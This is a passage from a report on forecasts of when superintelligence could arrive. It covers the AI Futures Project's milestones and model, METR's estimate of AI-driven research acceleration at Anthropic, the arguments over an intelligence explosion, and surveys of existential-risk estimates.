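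Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including very low ones. That works for measures that are cheap or useful for other reasons, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict AI development. They say restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. One reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would make it worse.

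## Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive

Any estimate of the risk over the next ten or twenty years depends on how soon superintelligence could arrive, and in November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates much earlier. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, the group where Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland work. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group's forecasts use four milestones:

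| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
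| Artificial superintelligence | Ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

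The first milestone covers only AI research, and AI could reach the second by matching the best human experts without far exceeding them, so neither is superintelligence in the usual sense. News reports tend to leave out this distinction.

### Other current forecasts

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He uses "superintelligence" for systems that can only automate AI research, which is a weaker definition than the table's.

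*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. "Superhuman AI" could mean any of the last three milestones in the table, which might be years apart.

In December 2025, a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI arriving by 2030. A forecast of superintelligence based on this one would have to add the time from AGI to superintelligence.

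Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. The expert panel's median year for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2050. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that he and Lifland differ mainly over what benchmark scores mean. Someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing people's jobs can expect rapid benchmark progress and still expect a long wait for AGI.

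### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The group calculates dates with a computer model, and each author then adjusts the results by judgement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the version the group used at the start of 2026. The model's inputs include the growth of computing power and of the human research workforce, and how fast AI is getting better at coding and research. Only some of the values come from data, and the rest are the authors' intuitive guesses. The model treats better algorithms as extra computing power and combines the two into a single quantity, "effective compute".

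The first stage ends with an Automated Coder. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecast takes METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete and extends the trend to a length that is a guess at what full automation would require. It also allows for the trend to change. Growth in chip production, investment or energy supply could slow down, and AI could speed up the research that improves it, which would bring the date forward.

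In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. An Automated Coder lets a company run experiments faster, but people still decide which ones to run. The stage ends when AI also matches the best human researcher in research taste, making it a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long that takes depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding becomes automatic, and on how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the research.

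In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. New ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, but the AI also becomes better at finding them. If the AI's improvement outweighs the growing difficulty, each doubling of its abilities takes less time than the one before, and superintelligence can follow within months. Otherwise, progress slows and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of an Automated Coder, and a 60% chance within three years.

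Running the model many times with different inputs produces a spread of dates. After his own adjustments, Lifland's forecast in December 2025 gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The probability rises from 10% to 50% in five years, but takes more than fifty years to reach 90%. The early dates come from scenarios in which current trends continue or accelerate, and the late ones from scenarios in which something stalls. Superintelligence is expected later, so its range is wider still. Kokotajlo's forecast in January 2026 gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and 90% by 2195.

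### What changed between January and November 2026

AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Most of that change came from a better method of modelling how AI speeds up AI research, not from new evidence. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's 50% date for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

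In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, because nobody knows what task length corresponds to one. One extends the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extends "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If uplift is $U$ and the amount above 1 doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

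$$D\times\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{Automated Coder}}-1}{U_{\text{now}}-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the amount of this speed-up above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028.

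Kokotajlo's evidence for the present speed-up was mixed. Anthropic employees gave an average estimate of 4-fold in a survey, while a METR study measured between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Changing only the speed-up to 1.04-fold would delay Kokotajlo's date by just two years, to the spring of 2030, and so would changing only the doubling time from five months to ten. His method depends most on the growth continuing.

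All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all of them, and the group admitted that its members might have unconsciously chosen values to suit their existing views. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. He lowered its probability of an Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and of one arriving by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

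The August update also settled whether the forecasts allow for governments or companies slowing AI down, which the forecasters hadn't agreed on before. They now forecast what would happen if AI were developed as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who agrees with them about the technology but thinks a slowdown is likely should therefore expect later dates.

The November change followed METR's 5 November report on Anthropic. According to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. Since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%, AI would be making overall progress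 about 1.7 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

These figures are uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. At 1.1-fold, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8%. METR also concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but it removed the evidence for this from the public version of its report.

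The authors of the November update then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
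| Run the full model, keeping only futures that match METR's 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The earliest date comes from the most complicated method. The forecasters discarded every simulated future in which AI wasn't already speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In Kokotajlo's version, this removed more than 96% of them. The remaining futures fit the present, but a model that so rarely predicted the present may be wrong about other things too. The forecasters looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over six months is slower than the growth in most of the futures they had kept.

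All five dates fall within about a year and a half of each other. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the estimates were independent, but several of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic and most assume that a recent trend will continue. A sixth method, a simple model by researcher Tom Davidson, forecasts superintelligence itself and puts it about a year away. It assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, which is one of the main points in dispute.

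In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. His move to 2027 less than three months later may have been reasonable, since something he had thought very unlikely appeared to have happened. Mowshowitz thought many people were only now responding to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. But in December 2025 Kokotajlo's group had pushed its dates back by several years, so its next revision could easily be earlier or later.

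### The chance of AGI within twenty years

The expert panel and the specialists at the Summit on Existential Security both forecast AGI, and their answers give a rough chance of its arrival by 2046. The panel's medians imply about one in three, if a straight line joins the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for 2039 and 2050 (2046 is seven-elevenths of the way along):

$$0.80\times\left(0.25+0.25\times\tfrac{7}{11}\right)\approx 0.80\times 0.41\approx 0.33$$

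Any other curve through the same two points would give an answer between 20% and 40%. With the superforecasters' median year of 2047, the chance by 2046 is just under 40%.

Every specialist who answered the summit's question in February 2026 gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2045. Half of them gave it at least a 50% chance by 2033, and presumably a much higher one by 2046. Even the most cautious of them thought AGI by 2046 was more likely than the panel's combined figures imply.

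The one-in-three figure is a product of medians, so it may not match any panellist's forecast. A panellist who gave the median answer of 80% for this century might have given 2040 or 2070 as the year.

AGI is also not the same as superintelligence. If superintelligence can't arrive before AGI, the panel's figures imply at most a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by 2046. Someone who accepts that figure, and thinks superintelligence would follow by the deadline in half of the cases where AGI arrives, would put the chance at one in six. The limit isn't strict, because the panel's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour. A company could build superintelligence in secret, or at enormous expense, before any system met that test. Similarly, a specialist who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 could give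 superintelligence a much lower chance by 2046 if they expect a ten-year gap between the two.

Both groups also answered before METR's report on Anthropic. If they reacted to it as the AI Futures Project did, their figures would now be higher.

### How forecasts of 2025 turned out

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked people to predict how far AI would advance by the end of the year. The 421 participants came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and were unusually expectant and worried. Half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

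| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
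| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the five tests were fairly good, except for Cybench. The revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Part of that error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even with an up-to-date figure, the two- to threefold growth that many participants expected would have given at most $19 billion.

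The FrontierMath question also shows how far one piece of news can move forecasts. During the survey, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before this, and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The later group was right to react to the news but slightly overreacted. The forecasters who revised their timelines in November 2026 may have overreacted too, though one question is weak evidence for this.

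People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the results of the five tests about as accurately as people who expected them later. Their average scores were −0.014 and 0.059 respectively, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Those who expected the machines by 2030 tended to predict higher test results, but this had little effect on their average score.

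This is often the only kind of evidence available on whose timelines to trust, and here it favours neither side. It is also weak evidence about people with very long timelines, because hardly any took part. About 90% of the participants expected human-level machines by 2040, so most of the "later" group expected them in the 2030s. Someone like Erdil could have predicted all five test results correctly without having to change his mind about AGI.

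In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked at a wider set of forecasts in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. Todd, who is on the expert panel, had predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% in September 2026. The largest miss was in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, now published. The median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054, but the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026.

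AI has advanced somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final phase, from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now.

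## Arguments over whether superintelligence will arrive within twenty years

The main reason to expect superintelligence soon is that AI would take over AI research and speed it up, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced this idea in 1966 as an "intelligence explosion". Past forecasts are a poor guide to superintelligence because such an explosion would break with the past trend in AI progress. Ordinary progress could also produce superintelligence by 2046, but forecasts that put it only a few years away depend on AI speeding up its own development.

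### When progress feeds on itself

Companies have so far made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas by hiring more researchers and buying more computers. If AI did the research, better software would also increase the research effort. For example, halving the computing power needed to run an AI model would let the same computers run twice as many copies. Progress would speed up only if this added effort more than made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

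Suppose AI does all the research, the stock of computers stays fixed, and software takes 12 months to become twice as efficient. The next doubling begins with twice as much research labour, so it takes 9 months if it needs 1.5 times as much work as the first (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), and 15 months if it needs 2.5 times as much.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Each needs 1.5 times the work of the last | Each needs 2.5 times the work of the last |
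|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 9 months | 15 months |
| 3rd | 7 months | 19 months |
| 4th | 5 months | 23 months |
| 5th | 4 months | 29 months |
| Total time for a 32-fold gain | About 3 years | About 8 years |

In the accelerating case, each doubling of software efficiency comes so much sooner than the last that any number of doublings would fit within four years. Some physical limit would stop this, but nobody knows how good the software could get first. In the fading case, progress slows, but software efficiency would still double eight times in twenty years, a 256-fold gain, and companies would presumably be adding computers too. So superintelligence could arrive by 2046 without an explosion, although nobody knows whether a 256-fold gain would be enough.

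Researchers usually describe this balance with a number called $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. (In the table, $r$ is about 1.7 and 0.8.) A common way to estimate it is

$$r=\frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of inputs to AI research}}$$

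Tom Davidson's simple model puts superintelligence about a year away, but *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines one reason it may take longer. Some new algorithms help more in larger training runs, so past gains from algorithms depended partly on growth in computing power. Computing power would be nearly fixed during an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

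In Davidson's made-up example, a company's 2025 algorithms would have needed about 3.3 times as much computing power as its 2026 algorithms to match its 2026 model. At the 2025 scale, the new algorithms' advantage would have been only 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that the real correction is small. But even the correction in his example would lower $r$ by about a quarter, because growth rates depend on the logarithms of these figures. An estimate of 1.2 would become 0.9, which means AI progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Only AI companies have the data to determine the size of the correction, and Davidson wants them to publish it.

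The claim that gains would compound is the least tested part of the argument. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about how much AI research AI can do and whether that research has sped up.

### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published a follow-up in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

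Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluded those with unclear outcomes. According to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference (running finished models).

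Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

People still make the most important decisions. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning was a tiny part of what agents produced, and that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In a survey of 101 people for the November report, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so agents make research labour about 1.7 times as productive.

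Research also depends on computing power, so a 1.7-fold gain in labour should speed up overall progress by less than that. Before METR's assessment of Anthropic, Todd similarly judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to greatly accelerate progress.

### Whether progress has sped up

METR's November figures for Anthropic imply that AI was speeding up overall progress there by a factor of about 1.7, which is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI survey unless AI helps Anthropic considerably more than it helps OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

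Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

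The blogger nostalgebraist suggested another explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress on a combined index of benchmarks roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025. If Anthropic was only then getting the full benefit of the same technique, each company sped up once, and coding agents need not have caused either speed-up.

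METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes about 80% of the current extra speed to AI, based on interviews and internal data that nostalgebraist couldn't see. A second increase in Anthropic's pace would be much better evidence that AI is responsible, because a late-arriving technique should produce only one increase.

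OpenAI's data show a sharper change. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, calculates that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

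This doesn't mean that AI overall is improving seven times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's sample of code is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

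Broader indices of capability don't show the same break. METR suggests this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Even if the break is real, AI may not have caused it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, two years of human research produced results all at once, and the company had spare computing power to use with it. OpenAI's own interviews fit this account for the earlier part of the change, since staff credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AI may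 therefore have contributed to the latest improvements without causing the original break.

### Choosing experiments and finding new ideas

If AI could only carry out instructions, human judgement would continue to limit the speed of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI's judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

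This is strong evidence against the idea that AI is good at coding but can't choose experiments. It is weaker evidence that AI can choose a research programme, since someone else had picked the eight problems. A researcher at a company also has to decide which problems are worth months of work, often without knowing whether the problems can be solved.

A result in mathematics is a clearer case of AI finding something new. The method taught in schools for multiplying two square grids of numbers, called matrices, takes about $n^3$ steps, where $n$ is the number of rows. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible value is 9/4, or 2.25, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and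 Not 2*. At that exponent, doubling the number of rows multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method.

Training AI consists largely of multiplying matrices, but this result won't necessarily reduce the computation required. Earlier methods with low exponents save work only on matrices far larger than anyone uses. The result matters more as evidence that AI can find both a new algorithm and a proof that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, on a problem experts had studied for decades.

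A computer checked the exponent in the proof, which removes most of the doubt about whether it is right. AI's mathematics is less reliable without such a check. OpenAI released a large set of results on 6 October, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find such an error by reading the argument, but testing whether a new way of training AI works at full scale may take an expensive experiment.

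### Computing power and experiment time

An AI agent can write code in minutes, but an experiment that trains a model for a week still takes a week. Suppose a research project spends half its time on human work and half waiting for experiments. If AI did all the human work instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to become the bottleneck as others are automated, and says computing power may become more important too.

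The company's experience in August suggests that computing power is already scarce. New security rules led it to cut the computing power for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the cut by using more computing power on other models, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments to run.

AI can loosen this limit by choosing better experiments. If the 2.3-fold gain from *TasteVal* applied to the imaginary project, its experiments would take 22% of the original time instead of 50%, and the whole project would go 4.6 times as fast. AI might also find ways to learn more from small experiments, though the benefits of some algorithms appear only in large ones, as in Davidson's example.

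*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some support to both sides. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computing power in training than outsiders had assumed. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

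Scarce computing power is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will follow within months of automated research, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will arrive by 2046, because companies have twenty years to build more computers and run more experiments. A shortage would delay superintelligence past 2046 only if the computing power needed were enormous or investment slowed a great deal.

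### Work that nobody can check automatically

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell whether an answer is right, as it often can in coding and mathematics. Business strategies, legal judgements and new research directions are much harder to score. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

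Benchmarks need gradable answers, so they leave out much of what makes a job difficult. This fits Ege Erdil's view that AGI is several decades away.

Much of METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic also comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of its four measures of AI capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, did not speed up. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, the faster progress depends partly on what companies train for, even in coding. OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop".

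The other side can answer that AI research is fairly easy to check. A researcher with an idea for improving pretraining can test it by training a small model and measuring its loss. AI might therefore get much better at AI research while remaining mediocre at other open-ended work, and then find a better way to learn that work. Pretraining also improves many abilities at once. According to Lorica, lower loss has come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

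This answer is plausible for the first part of the chain, in which AI speeds up AI research. But superintelligence requires more than skill at AI research, so AI will eventually have to master other open-ended work. *TasteVal* suggests that AI's judgement is improving quickly, at least on problems where success can be measured. There is stronger evidence that AI will soon be far better than people at mathematics and coding than that superintelligence will arrive soon.

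### Data from the real world

Some skills may require experience that a computer can't generate. A doctor learns from how patients respond to treatment, and a manager learns from decisions whose results may take years to appear. If AI needs the same feedback, faster AI research can do little to speed up that feedback.

The past importance of data gives this objection some support. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each of those years. They trained small models on the combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had reduced the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold (about 3.6 doublings of efficiency), while better models and training methods had reduced it 3.7-fold (about 1.9 doublings).

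However, much of the improvement in data came from better ways of selecting and filtering text, which is software work that AI may be able to do. The study also used very small training runs and did not cover reinforcement learning, in which models can produce many of their own examples. It shows that an AI researcher who improved only model design would miss the largest source of past gains, but not that the remaining gains must come from new data about the physical world.

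The need for such data probably varies greatly between tasks. Mathematics needs almost none, while predicting the effects of a new drug may need trials that last for years. An AI system could gain more experience than any one person by learning from many hospitals or companies at once, but it would still have to wait for the results. People who already use AI for this kind of work would also be collecting data for it. These delays matter much less over twenty years than over two, unless institutions refuse to share their data or to let AI do the work.

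### Slow effects and slow progress

People who expect AI to change the world slowly can still disagree about superintelligence. One may think that AI will remain worse than people at many kinds of work, while another may expect AI to surpass people at everything but think that hospitals, courts and companies will take decades to reorganise around it.

Kapoor and his colleagues mostly doubt the speed of AI's effects. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. Erdil's doubts are about capability. Only doubts of that kind bear directly on whether superintelligence will exist by 2046, because a superintelligent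 system could exist for years before hospitals, for example, started using it.

Slow adoption of AI could still delay superintelligence indirectly. AI companies buy computers with revenue and investment, and they may run short of both if customers are slow to find uses for AI. Slow adoption would also limit the real-world data that AI could learn from.

But adoption inside AI companies has been extremely fast. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, median use had risen to more than $600 a day at list prices, and by October to $2,400. The people whose work could start a feedback loop build the technology themselves, can fix its faults and have an obvious reason to use it. Slow adoption of new tools at ordinary companies is therefore weak evidence about how quickly these people will adopt AI.

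### What 25 researchers thought

People inside AI companies and academics also have different expectations. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had in the past, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

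Participants broadly agreed on how the automation of AI research would begin. Seventeen expected AI to become very good at coding and then gradually take on more of the research. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Participants disagreed about whether this would lead to explosive growth. In sixteen interviews, they gave technical reasons for doubt. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. Two participants thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would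 struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new concepts. Field and colleagues found that company staff regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and that their leaders encouraged it. One participant said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

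Company staff may know more, because they see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail. They may also be biased, because people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies benefit when investors believe in it too. Academics have reasons for caution, including decades of failed promises about AI and a culture that rewards criticism. The interviews can't show which of these influences is stronger. Comparing the same people's views before and after they moved between universities and companies would be a better test.

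The sample also favours people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, some because they had written about recursive self-improvement or because earlier participants had recommended them. Only 25 agreed to take part.

All the interviews took place before the 2026 evidence appeared. When Field and colleagues asked participants what would change their minds, five mentioned demonstrations such as AI discovering a new algorithm or training a model by itself. The matrix multiplication result is a clear example of a new algorithm. One company researcher was waiting for AI to complete 40-hour tasks, which he thought might take another five doublings of task length. Some of the academics who saw major obstacles in 2025 may since have become less confident about them.

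### What each side expects by 2028 and 2030

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. The AI Futures Project expects that by the end of 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development, there will be one good enough to replace the best human researchers. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. If they are right, people's role in AI research should shrink rapidly over the next two years, and progress should speed up again without a matching increase in computing power.

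The sceptics' explanations lead to different expectations, although most of the sceptics haven't attached dates to them:

| | If AI research is feeding on itself | If the sceptics' explanations are right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028 | Falls by 0.31 or more, as at the recent rate | Falls more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare computing power, by as little as 0.04 at the old rate |
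| Anthropic's progress on combined benchmarks | Speeds up again | Stays near its new pace or slows down |
| Work inside AI companies by 2028 | AI chooses research directions as well as running experiments | People still choose the directions and often have to correct AI |
| Open-ended work by 2030 | AI catches up with its performance in mathematics and coding | A wide gap remains |

A continued fall in loss would not prove that AI was responsible, because companies will also have more computers and researchers. The most informative result would be faster progress at a company whose computing power and staff had hardly grown. Outsiders could check this only if companies published those figures.

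If none of the signs of acceleration appear by 2030, forecasts of superintelligence in the late 2020s will have been wrong, as will the claim that AI was already accelerating its own development in 2026. The case for superintelligence by 2046 would be weaker but still plausible, because AI could improve enough over the following sixteen years at a steady or gradually slowing pace. If AI is choosing its own research directions by 2028 and progress is still accelerating, Erdil's forecast of several decades will be much harder to defend.

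## Where the differences come from

The medians in the main studies range from 0.12% to 25%, about a 200-fold difference. Differences in the questions and in the people who answered them both contribute to this gap.

| Group | Date | Event | Deadline | Median risk | Median arrival year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% | After 2030 (1% chance of AGI by then) |
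| Tournament AI experts | June–October 2022 | Same | 2100 | 3% | After 2030 (9% chance of AGI by then) |
| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | As above |
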